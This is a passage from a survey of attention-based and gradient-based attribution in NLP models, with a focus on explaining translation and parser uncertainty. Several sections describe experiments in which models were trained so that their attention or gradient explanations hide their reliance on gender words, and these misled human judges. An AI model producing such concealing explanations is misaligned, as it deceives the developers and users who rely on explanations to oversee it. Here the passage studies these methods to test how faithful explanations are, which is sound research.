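Under the strongest penalty, the attention weight on gender words in a BiLSTM fell from 50.3% to less than 0.01%. Accuracy was 96.7%, compared with 96.4% for normal training and 93.3% for a model given text without the gender words. The manipulated model must therefore still have used them. The same approach worked on BERT, even when the penalty applied to the head that gave those words the most weight. On a sentiment task, however, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT's hardly changed.

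The researchers found two ways that models got around the penalty. A BiLSTM can move information about a hidden word into neighbouring encoder states. On a task where pronouns determined the answer, the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, and the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. A model without an encoder can't do this, and it got only about 50% right in the same test. Instead, it had compensated for the small attention weights by making the hidden words' vectors longer, and the weights don't show this.

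The translation experiments are the most relevant to soft alignments. In a normal English-to-German model, 20.6% of the attention weight fell on the source words that an alignment program had matched to the output. A penalty reduced this to 7.0%, while BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced it to 1.1%, with a BLEU score of 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model with uniform attention. In artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, some manipulated models attended one or two positions away from the correct one. Distributing uncertainty in proportion to attention weight in such a model would assign it to the neighbouring words, much as attention highlighted "to" instead of "calendar event" in Dong and colleagues' example.

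Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students biographies with highlighted words. With the original attention weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced none, although the model was still using gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights also concealed the influence of gender, but the students rated them only 1.00 because the weights usually concentrated on one uninformative word.

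Three people are too few to estimate how often such explanations would mislead others. The experiments also needed a deliberate training penalty, so they don't show that normally trained models give small attention weights to words they rely on. But they do show that a small attention weight doesn't prove a model ignored a word.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

The weak correlations count against attention only if gradients and similar methods are reliable. Jain and Wallace did not claim that these methods provide the true answer. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether the methods agree with one another.

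They compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference input, and two approximations of Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding a word to the input, taken over every order in which the words could be added. They used five datasets and two models, a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For DistilBERT they combined the attention weights with rollout. The table gives the range of average τ values and leaves out pairs of methods where one is based on the other:

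| Model and task | Attention with attribution methods | Attribution methods with one another |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, single texts | 0.11–0.25 | 0.44–0.87 |
| BiLSTM, pairs of texts | 0.01–0.32 | 0.16–0.50 |
| DistilBERT, all tasks | 0.05–0.27 | 0.00–0.29 |

Jain and Wallace's argument holds up well for the BiLSTM with single texts, where the other methods largely agreed with one another and attention was the exception. It fails for DistilBERT, where attention agreed with the other methods about as well as they agreed with one another. Even the two approximations of Shapley values, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other.

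Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, Kendall's τ, which gives every pair of words equal importance, including pairs that hardly matter. In one sentence where the average τ was 0.01, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically". Suppose two methods choose the same top two words out of 20, in the same order, but rank the other 18 in unrelated orders. Of the 190 pairs, 153 involve only the unimportant words and contribute nothing on average, so τ is about 37/190, or 0.19, while Overlap@2 is 1. The low τ values from both studies therefore can't be compared directly with Dong and colleagues' overlap scores of 0.5 to 0.8.

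Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating attention by its correlation with other methods. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the results match their intuitions. That would help someone choose a readable display, but it only tests whether an explanation seems plausible. The students in Pruthi and colleagues' study found a false explanation plausible.

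### Misleading gradients

A model's developer can manipulate gradients too. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, added the outputs of a small second network to those of a BERT classifier. They trained the second network to give every class nearly the same score but have large gradients at words of their choice. This is possible because a function can be steep without changing much. For example, $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ never goes above 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

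In a sentiment classifier, they made the first word of each text seem important. It had the highest gradient-times-input score in 8.3% of texts before the manipulation and in 99.5% afterwards, although 99% of the predictions stayed the same. With SmoothGrad, the first word ranked highest in 98.3% of texts after the manipulation. The manipulation had little effect on integrated gradients, which ranked the first word highest in 2.2% of texts before and 2.8% afterwards. The sine example shows why. Adding up its slope from 0 to $x$ gives only the change in its value, which is at most 0.001, because the steep rises and falls cancel.

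But this resistance weakened when the researchers also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the sentiment texts. As with Pruthi and colleagues' models, this took deliberate effort and access to the parameters. Both attention and gradients can be manipulated to hide what a model uses, so the possibility of manipulation is not a good reason to prefer one over the other for a model trained without it.

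### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers should first decide who needs the explanation and why. Most of the papers in the dispute are implicitly written for model developers who want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradient-based attribution, relevance propagation and word removal were designed to find those words, whereas attention was designed to improve the model. Bastings and Filippova also see little practical advantage in attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software and one backward pass.

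This is a strong argument for trying those methods first, but it is based on their purpose and doesn't show how well they work. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of them have given unreliable or unintuitive results. Removing a word may change the prediction simply because the remaining text looks unlike the training data. They also think that a score for each word can explain a complex model only in a very narrow sense, since it doesn't show how words combine.

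Dong and colleagues had in mind users who want to reword a request, not developers. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attention may suit other users and goals, and they cite a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. Faithfulness still matters for rewording, because changing a highlighted word helps only if the parser's uncertainty depends on that word.

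They also question the choice of tasks. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones seriously harms a translation model, while even random weights hardly affect text classification. Results from classifiers may therefore underestimate how informative attention is in a semantic parser, which, like a translation model, produces an output sequence. However, Pruthi and colleagues' translation experiments show that attention can be useful without focusing on the matching words.

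### Newer experiments on language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in small language models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every layer and head. Unlike Jain and Wallace, they let the change affect all the later layers. With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The change had no clear effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, mixed effects on those of OPT-1.3B, and possibly harmful effects on those of LLaMA-3.2-3B.

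They conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. The result fits the 2019 shuffling experiments, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the missing effects concern tokens 40 to 90 positions back. The LLaMA results also come from only two random seeds.

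Attention does better in comparisons across models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention each token received in 100 documents, using 16 language models from six families. The ranking from one model had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of the others. For three gradient-based estimates of influence, the figure was 0.66 to 0.78. Rankings from different documents had a correlation of only about 0.03, so the agreement between models isn't simply due to a shared tendency to favour certain positions.

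The consistency between models could still come from a shared preference for certain kinds of token. It also doesn't show that attention is faithful, because two models may give a word similar attention but use it differently. But the result counts against the idea that attention patterns in language models are mostly arbitrary. Attention rankings are also not always stable within one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) added small random changes to DistilBERT's parameters, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.64. For 88% of the neighbouring token pairs, the order changed in more than a tenth of the comparisons. After fine-tuning, which changed the parameters much less than the noise did, this was true of only 14.5% of the pairs.

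Other recent work uses attention weights as one part of an attribution method. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and the joint contributions of word pairs. But its method that combines attention weights with gradients was competitive with a standard approximation of Shapley values and needed far less computation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also uses gradients to weight the information that attention passes on. It replaces the softmax weights with a less concentrated version because the softmax weights put too much weight on a few tokens.

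*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns how much weight to give each attention head from the effects of removing parts of the input. Its scores were about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. So attention weights in language models can contain a lot of information about which tokens matter, but it takes gradients or removal experiments to find out which heads to trust.

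None of these papers repeats the full 2019 comparison on a large language model, and all of them explain predictions or generated text, not uncertainty. The method with learned head weights could probably explain uncertainty if it were trained on how removing a token changes the entropy of the output instead of its probability. It could then also give negative scores to tokens that reduce uncertainty, which the raw attention weights can't do.

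## Tests that remove input words

Attention weights and gradients can rank input words differently, and comparing the rankings doesn't show which is right. In a deletion test, researchers check a ranking against the model's behaviour by removing the words that an attribution method ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the original output falls. If those words mattered, the probability should fall further than when researchers remove random words. They can also keep only the highest-ranked words and measure how closely the new prediction matches the original.

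*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates the second version with the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Suppose a sentiment model gives the positive class a probability of 0.78 for the whole text, 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" alone and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction.

Many tests remove the input in steps. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked one, and measures the probability of the output after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a better ranking, because the probability fell sooner.

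### Removing encoder states

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an early deletion test on attention weights in classifiers for question topics and review ratings. They set some of a trained model's attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of encoder states would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training.

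Some of the models computed attention over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. For the recurrent models of this kind, Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the highest weight with removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, the predicted class changed when they removed the highest-weighted sentence but not when they removed the random one. The reverse happened in fewer than 3% of texts. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the class, probably because several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same class.

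They therefore removed positions one after another until the predicted class changed, and counted the removals. They compared removal in order of attention weight with three other orders: random, by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of that derivative and the weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, ordering by derivative needed fewer removals than ordering by attention weight for most texts. In all 16, the texts where the derivatives did better outnumbered those where attention did better by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by product often needed slightly fewer removals than ordering by derivative.

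Serrano and Smith don't derive the effect of a removal, but it follows from their linear classification layer. Take two competing classes, let $m_k$ be the difference between their logits that encoder state $k$ would produce alone, and ignore any bias. The model's actual difference is $m = \sum_k r_k m_k$. Removing state $k$ and rescaling the other weights changes it by

$$m_{\setminus k} - m = \frac{r_k}{1 - r_k}\,(m - m_k)$$

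The attention weight is $r_k$, and the derivative of $m$ with respect to it is $m_k$. Their product includes both factors, so this test suits the product almost by construction. Suppose three states have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of $m_k$ of 1, 1 and 6. The difference $m$ is then 1.5, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.82. Removing the third state lowers this probability to 0.73, while removing the first, which has the largest weight, raises it to 0.90.

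These derivatives are taken with respect to the attention weights, not the word vectors, so the results don't show that ordinary gradient-based attribution identifies important words better than attention does. Serrano and Smith also removed encoder states rather than words, and the remaining states can still contain information about the word at the removed position.

The experiments suggest that how much the encoder mixes words matters a lot. Recurrent models with attention over all the words of a text often kept their decision until a large fraction of the states had been removed. Models whose encoder combined only neighbouring words changed their decision much sooner, and models without an encoder sooner still. Without an encoder, attention generally did as well as the derivatives or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed better with other measures when the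 encoder didn't mix words.

### Unfamiliar texts and retraining

Removing the words themselves avoids the problem of mixed encoder states. However, Bastings and Filippova warned that the output may then change only because the remaining text is unlike the training data.

One response to this problem is to include texts with missing words in the training data, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends. Judging by accuracy, the altered texts were much less unfamiliar to models trained this way, however the researchers removed words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model on masked texts before the test and checks whether each masked text resembles the model's training data.

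Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the 10% of tokens ranked most important in each text, trained a new model on the masked texts, and used it to rank the remaining tokens before masking another 10%. They repeated this at every step. The new ranking is necessary because several words in a text can give the same information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely only on "great", and a faithful method would then give "liked" a low score. Once "great" is masked, a new model can still classify the review from "liked", which makes the original ranking look wrong. With a new ranking, "liked" gets a high score and is masked next.

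Their score is the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the method's ranking, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of 0 means that the ranking did no better than chance. For BiLSTMs with attention, the averages over five training runs were:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
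| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| bAbI 1 (artificial questions) | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

No method scored best on every dataset. Attention had the highest average on five of the eight, but its confidence interval didn't overlap with the others only on SNLI. On SST it scored clearly lower than integrated gradients. The model mattered as much as the task. With RoBERTa, a transformer, integrated gradients scored 56.7 on SNLI instead of −13.9. Madsen and colleagues didn't test attention on RoBERTa because there is no single way to turn its many attention heads into one ranking.

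The results weaken Jain and Wallace's argument that attention explains a model poorly because it correlates weakly with gradients. On the diabetes data, Jain and Wallace found a τ of only about 0.4 between the two, but in these tests both attention and the gradient norm could be used to find words that the retrained models needed.

Retraining can make a good ranking look worse than it is. If the test masks "bad" in negative reviews because it is evidence for the negative class, any "bad" that remains visible becomes evidence of a positive review, and the new model can learn this. Another problem is that retraining measures whether new models can do without the words, rather than whether the original model used them, so it doesn't directly explain why a particular parser was uncertain.

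### Learning which attention heads to trust

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry use removal experiments to solve the problem that kept attention out of the RoBERTa comparison. The usual shortcut is to average the weights over all heads and layers. They use a match report and the question "How many yards was Neil Rackers' shortest field goal?" to show why this can fail. One head gave large weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his field goals, while two others concentrated on apparently unrelated words. The average, which counts all heads equally, gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. In earlier experiments, averaging had worked well for some models and badly for others.

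Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of input token $i$ is

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar r_{\ell h, i}$$

where $\bar r_{\ell h,i}$ is the head's attention weight on the token, averaged over the output tokens that the user wants to explain. Suppose head A gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average scores them 0.35 and 0.40. With coefficients of 2 for A and 0.1 for B, the scores become 1.21 and 0.27.

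To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 prompts with the model's responses and made 32 altered versions of each prompt. In each version, they dropped each token with a probability of one half by preventing the model from attending to it in any layer. They then measured the probability of the original response given each version, and trained the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the logit of that probability and the summed scores of the remaining tokens. Once trained, AT2 needs only the attention weights to score the tokens in a new prompt.

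Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with average attention, the size of the gradient of the response's log-probability, and a linear model fitted separately to each example, using 32 to 256 removals. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini for summaries and questions about documents, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model for tracing answers back to its written reasoning. In one test, they removed the five highest-scored parts of the input. In another, they removed random sets of parts and checked whether the sums of the scores predicted the effects.

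AT2 consistently did better than average attention and the gradient, and about as well as separate linear models fitted using many removals. Average attention did especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2's coefficients worked almost as well when learned from a general collection of instructions instead of the task itself.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, the number needed to fit a separate model to each of 2,000 examples with 32 removals per example. After that, AT2 is more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 therefore suits someone who wants to explain many outputs of the same model.

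AT2 had an advantage over the gradient baseline because it had learned from the same kind of removal that the tests used, while the baseline had no training. The baseline also ignored the sign of the effect and the size of the input, and the researchers didn't test gradient times input or integrated gradients. The results are strong evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing words, but not that attention is inherently better than gradients.

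AT2 also adds up separate scores, so it can't represent combinations such as "not" and "good". Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention contributes to the whole output distribution, not just to the token the model picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to tokens relevant to both. This makes it harder to use attention to explain why the model wrote "cat", but might help explain why the choice was close. The weights still don't show which tokens made which word more likely.

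### Attention and gradients in language models

Basu and Chakraborty directly compared averaged attention with gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept each method's top 20% of tokens and compared the model's prediction from those tokens with its predictions from 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that a method beat, so chance is 50%.

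In the tests that deleted the other tokens, attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gradients often gave their highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a". Of the 18 results below 50%, 14 came from gradients.

But the ranking of the two methods depended on how the researchers removed words. When they replaced words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 on SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while that of gradients hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). In a small test with GPT-2, an older model, attention beat gradients when words were deleted (59.8% against 52.8%) but lost when an unknown-word token replaced them (12.9% against 22.0%). The ranking also depended on the prompt. On film reviews, one wording put attention 10.7 points ahead and another put it 11.8 points behind. GPT-2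 classified only 52% and 59% of the reviews correctly with these prompts, so the answers being explained were largely guesses.

Basu and Chakraborty's reply to the objection that removing words creates unfamiliar text is to use at least two kinds of removal and always compare with random words. If two very different kinds of removal lead to the same conclusion, the unfamiliar text is less likely to explain it. The random comparison matters because almost any removal lowers the output probability. In a related test on written reasoning, removing the steps that supposedly mattered most to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's sentiment judgements scored 0.86 on an older measure without random comparisons, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

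Huang and Chan, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used a gentler form of removal that sets each word vector to zero with a probability based on its score. They found that an earlier version of this test rewarded methods for keeping more words. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. After the researchers made every method keep the same expected number of words, the averages over five datasets were:

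| Test and model | Last-layer attention | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping important words, one model | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Keeping important words, other model | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.365 |
| Removing important words, one model | 0.768 | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Removing important words, other model | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.499 |

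The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Attention and gradients were nearly equal except in the third row, where the gap comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ. Without BoolQ, attention would average 0.567 and gradient times input 0.549. The methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words, so none of them was good at picking out a few decisive words.

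Removal tests can also miss words that a language model uses, because the model may have learned the same information in training. Deleting a sentence may then change the output little, even if the model normally takes the answer from that sentence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports that four well-known methods for tracing output to a supplied text also became unfaithful when the model had learned the same content in training.

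The effects of removing single words are also hard to generalise from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of removals across language models on BoolQ. The agreement score was 0.451 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words, while agreement on attention was nearly the same in both cases. Similar attention patterns in two models therefore don't imply that a word shifts both towards the same answer.

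### Measuring the change in uncertainty

All these tests measure effects on a prediction. A deletion test of uncertainty would measure

$$\Delta_k = H(x) - H(x_{\setminus k})$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the output distribution for the full text and $H(x_{\setminus k})$ the entropy without word $k$. The score is positive if removing the word makes the model more certain. Dropout variance could take the place of entropy. For an output of several tokens, the researchers would need to hold the earlier output tokens fixed, so that both measurements concern the same choice. A method would pass if removing its highest-ranked words lowered the uncertainty more than removing random words did.

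Testing how a removal affects the predicted class can't replace measuring the change in entropy. If removing a word changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the predicted class changes but the entropy stays the same. If a removal changes the probabilities of three classes from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first class keeps its probability but the entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.69.

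A method can even do well on a test of the predicted class by choosing words that reduce uncertainty. In the earlier example "the flight is at 9 in the morning", a method scores well on an ordinary deletion test by choosing "morning", because removing it makes 9 a.m. less likely. But removing it also makes the model less certain, so $\Delta_k$ is about −0.5. The noise test of 2018 had the same weakness.

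The objection about unfamiliar texts is more serious for uncertainty than for predictions. Dropout variance is supposed to rise when the input is unlike the training data, so deleting a word can itself add uncertainty and hide the uncertainty that the word had caused. Comparing with random removals would partly correct for this. Retraining is a poor solution because the uncertainty may come from the original model's parameters, which retraining replaces.

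Deleting words can also remove information the model needs. "The flight is at 9 o'clock" leaves two readings, with an entropy of 0.69 if they are equally likely. Without "9 o'clock", the flight could be at any hour. If the model considered all 24 equally likely, the entropy would be 3.18, so by this test "9 o'clock" reduces the uncertainty. That is correct compared with giving no time, but it is little help to a user who wants to know what to reword. Replacing "9 o'clock" with "9 a.m." would bring the entropy close to zero and identify the phrase as the one to change.

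## Tests against word alignments and translation errors marked by people

Some researchers have checked attributions against human labels rather than against the model's behaviour. In translation, bilingual annotators can mark which source word each output word translates, or which output words are wrong. A method does well if its highest scores fall on the words they marked.

### Alignment error rate

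Annotators who align a sentence pair by hand usually mark some links as sure ($S$). The possible links ($P$) include the sure ones and any others they would accept. If a method predicts the links $A$, its alignment error rate (AER) is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

For example, "the man sleeps" could be translated as "l'homme dort", with the sure links the–l', man–homme and sleeps–dort and the possible link man–l'. To turn attention weights into links, researchers usually take the input word with the largest weight for each output word. If these are "man" for "l'", "man" for "homme" and "the" for "dort", then one of the three predicted links is sure and two are possible, counting the sure one. The AER is 1 − (1 + 2)/(3 + 3) = 0.5, which papers often write as 50. Predicting exactly the three sure links would give an AER of 0.

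Only the largest weight counts here, as when the 2018 parser replaced unknown words, so a low AER doesn't show that uncertainty should be divided among the input words in proportion to their weights.

### Attention next to the aligned word

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of recurrent translation models with the links from fast-align, an automatic alignment program. They measured how often the largest weight fell on the word that fast-align chose, and how much of the total weight that word received:

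| Direction | Largest weight on aligned word | Share of weight on aligned word |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In their German-to-English example, all the links were off by one position, although the system translated well. They had no explanation for this, and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. The decoder may have learned to get each word from a neighbouring encoder state, as some of the models that Pruthi and colleagues manipulated did. But nobody had trained this model to hide anything, and a user could not notice the shift without a separate alignment.

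Attention can differ from a word alignment without being wrong. Koehn and Knowles point out that a model translating a verb may also need to attend to its subject and object, which can show which meaning of the verb is right. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, likewise present evidence that attention differs from alignment because it includes context words that influence the translation. These words may well be what makes a translation uncertain, but an alignment test counts attention to them as an error.

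### Alignments from smoothed gradients

In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) compared attention with gradients in an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words. They trained each model on German–English, English–French and Romanian–English in both directions, and tested it on 248 to 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned. Since the human alignments belonged to particular translations, the researchers forced the models to produce those translations and attributed the probability of each output token to the input words.

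Their own score was gradient times input, with and without SmoothGrad, which here averaged the scores over 30 noisy copies of the input. They also tried an older score, the mean absolute value of the gradient, which has no sign. The AERs for German to English were:

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
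| Mean absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

On the same data, fast-align had an AER of 28.4, and GIZA++, an older alignment program, had 21.0.

Smoothed gradient times input gave better alignments than attention in all 18 combinations of architecture and direction. Without smoothing, it was worse than attention for every LSTM and transformer. Ding, Xu and Koehn think the transformer is so nonlinear that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Adding the same noise to the input and averaging the attention weights usually made the alignments worse, so the noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. They chose the noise level using the transformer and 30 of the German–English test sentences, which may slightly inflate the transformer's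 German–English result, but they used the same level everywhere else.

They also let the models translate freely and compared the resulting alignments with automatically generated ones. Smoothed gradients again did much better than attention. For the German-to-English transformer, their alignment error rate (AER) was 26.6, compared with 50.2 for attention.

One reason they give is that the attention weights are the same whichever candidate word the model picks, while the gradient of each candidate's probability can point to a different source word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later made a similar point. This difference matters for an uncertain token, which by definition has more than one likely candidate.

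The other reason is the sign of the scores. In one German sentence, the unsigned gradient gave "nur" ("only") a high score for the output word "should". The signed score was strongly negative, so "nur" had made "should" less likely. Annotators link an output word only to the words it translates, so the signed method was right not to align the two. But a word that makes the chosen output less likely may be what made the model uncertain about it. A method therefore scores worse on an alignment test for highlighting some of the words that an explanation of uncertainty should include.

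Ding, Xu and Koehn themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for gradient methods, because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest tasks with clearer answers, such as finding the subject a verb must agree with.

### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined where attention fell when it missed the aligned word. They trained six-layer German-to-English transformers with four heads per layer. In the layer with the best alignments, 60.6% of the errors were output tokens that aligned to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker.

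These two tokens were attention sinks. In each of five models trained from different random starting points, one of them had a value vector close to zero. A large weight on that token therefore means that the decoder takes little from the source sentence and relies mainly on the translation so far.

To test this, they added noise either to all the source words or to all the earlier output words, and measured the variance of the next token's probability. This is much like the reference score of Dong and colleagues, except that it covers a whole sequence instead of one word. In a sentence that opens by addressing "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the earlier output, especially "ladies", and most of its attention went to the end of the source sentence. An annotator would link "gentlemen" to the German "kollegen", but the model hardly needed that source word to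 predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and".

The pattern held across the whole test set, where more than half of the attention went to the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words but only 6.8% of numbers. Prepositions can often be predicted from the previous word, as "for" can after "thanking", while a number has to come from the source.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights can be poor alignments and still explain the prediction. Their example supports this well, but they measured only one sentence in detail, and the evidence from word classes is indirect. However, as with BERT's separator token, the weights can be interpreted only together with the lengths of the value vectors.

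If the model had been uncertain about "gentlemen", the attention method would have missed "ladies", because it covers only the source sentence. It would have assigned most of the uncertainty to the end tokens. Leaving those out and rescaling the weights would have shifted most of the uncertainty to German words that the model had mostly ignored.

Their corrections also narrow the gap between attention and gradients. Attention from the best layer had an AER of 47.7. Setting the weights on the end tokens to zero reduced it to 39.3, and also weighting each head by the size of its gradients reduced it to 38.5. The smoothed gradients of Ding, Xu and Koehn had scored 36.4 in nearly the same setup. So most of the 17-point advantage that gradients had over attention in their transformer came from comparing gradients with a crude version of attention, which averaged all the heads of the last layer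 and included the end tokens.

### Explaining a quality score

Attention has its best results in a different translation task, quality estimation. A quality estimation model reads a source sentence and its machine translation, and predicts the score a person would give the translation. If the model bases a low score on translation errors, an attribution of the score should highlight the words that contain those errors. Researchers can test this by comparing the highlighted words with errors marked by people.

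Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues organised a competition on this task with four language pairs, described in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021). Annotators scored each translation and highlighted both the translated words that explained their score and the source words that had caused the errors. One Romanian sentence, about Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians, was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". Most annotators highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal", and one of the three also highlighted the date.

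The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45 to 0.67 for the translations and 0.42 to 0.56 for the source sentences (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The main measure in these experiments is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong word has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct word in the same sentence. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Suppose a method ranks five words, from highest score to lowest, as wrong, correct, wrong, correct, correct. It puts the wrong word higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct word, so the AUC is 0.83.

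Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, made a direct comparison between attention and integrated gradients. They used XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, and averaged the attention weights over the heads of a layer. They applied integrated gradients to the vectors inside the network instead of the word vectors, because whether a word is an error depends on the rest of the sentence and the source. For both methods, they chose the best layer using separate development data:

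| Language pair | AUC: attention | AUC: integrated gradients | Top word wrong: attention | Top word wrong: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 80% | 84% |
| Estonian–English | 0.65 | 0.66 | 52% | 72% |
| Nepali–English | 0.69 | 0.66 | 88% | 91% |

Attention ranked the words slightly better in two of the three language pairs, but integrated gradients were better at identifying a single wrong word in all three, so they would be the better choice here for highlighting one word.

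The labels in this study came from professional corrections, which are less precise than direct highlighting. In the sentence about the Serbian troops, the labels mark every word as wrong because the corrector changed the word order.

### Single attention heads against gradients

Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, tested more variants on the same model. They used a larger version of XLM-R with 24 layers of 16 heads. Instead of only averaging the heads, they also examined all 384 separately. Their AUCs for Romanian–English validation data, rounded to three decimals, were:

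| Method | Wrong words in the translation | Source words linked to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention times length of value vector | 0.814 | 0.785 |
| Attention between the two sentences only | 0.807 | 0.751 |
| Attention | 0.789 | 0.745 |
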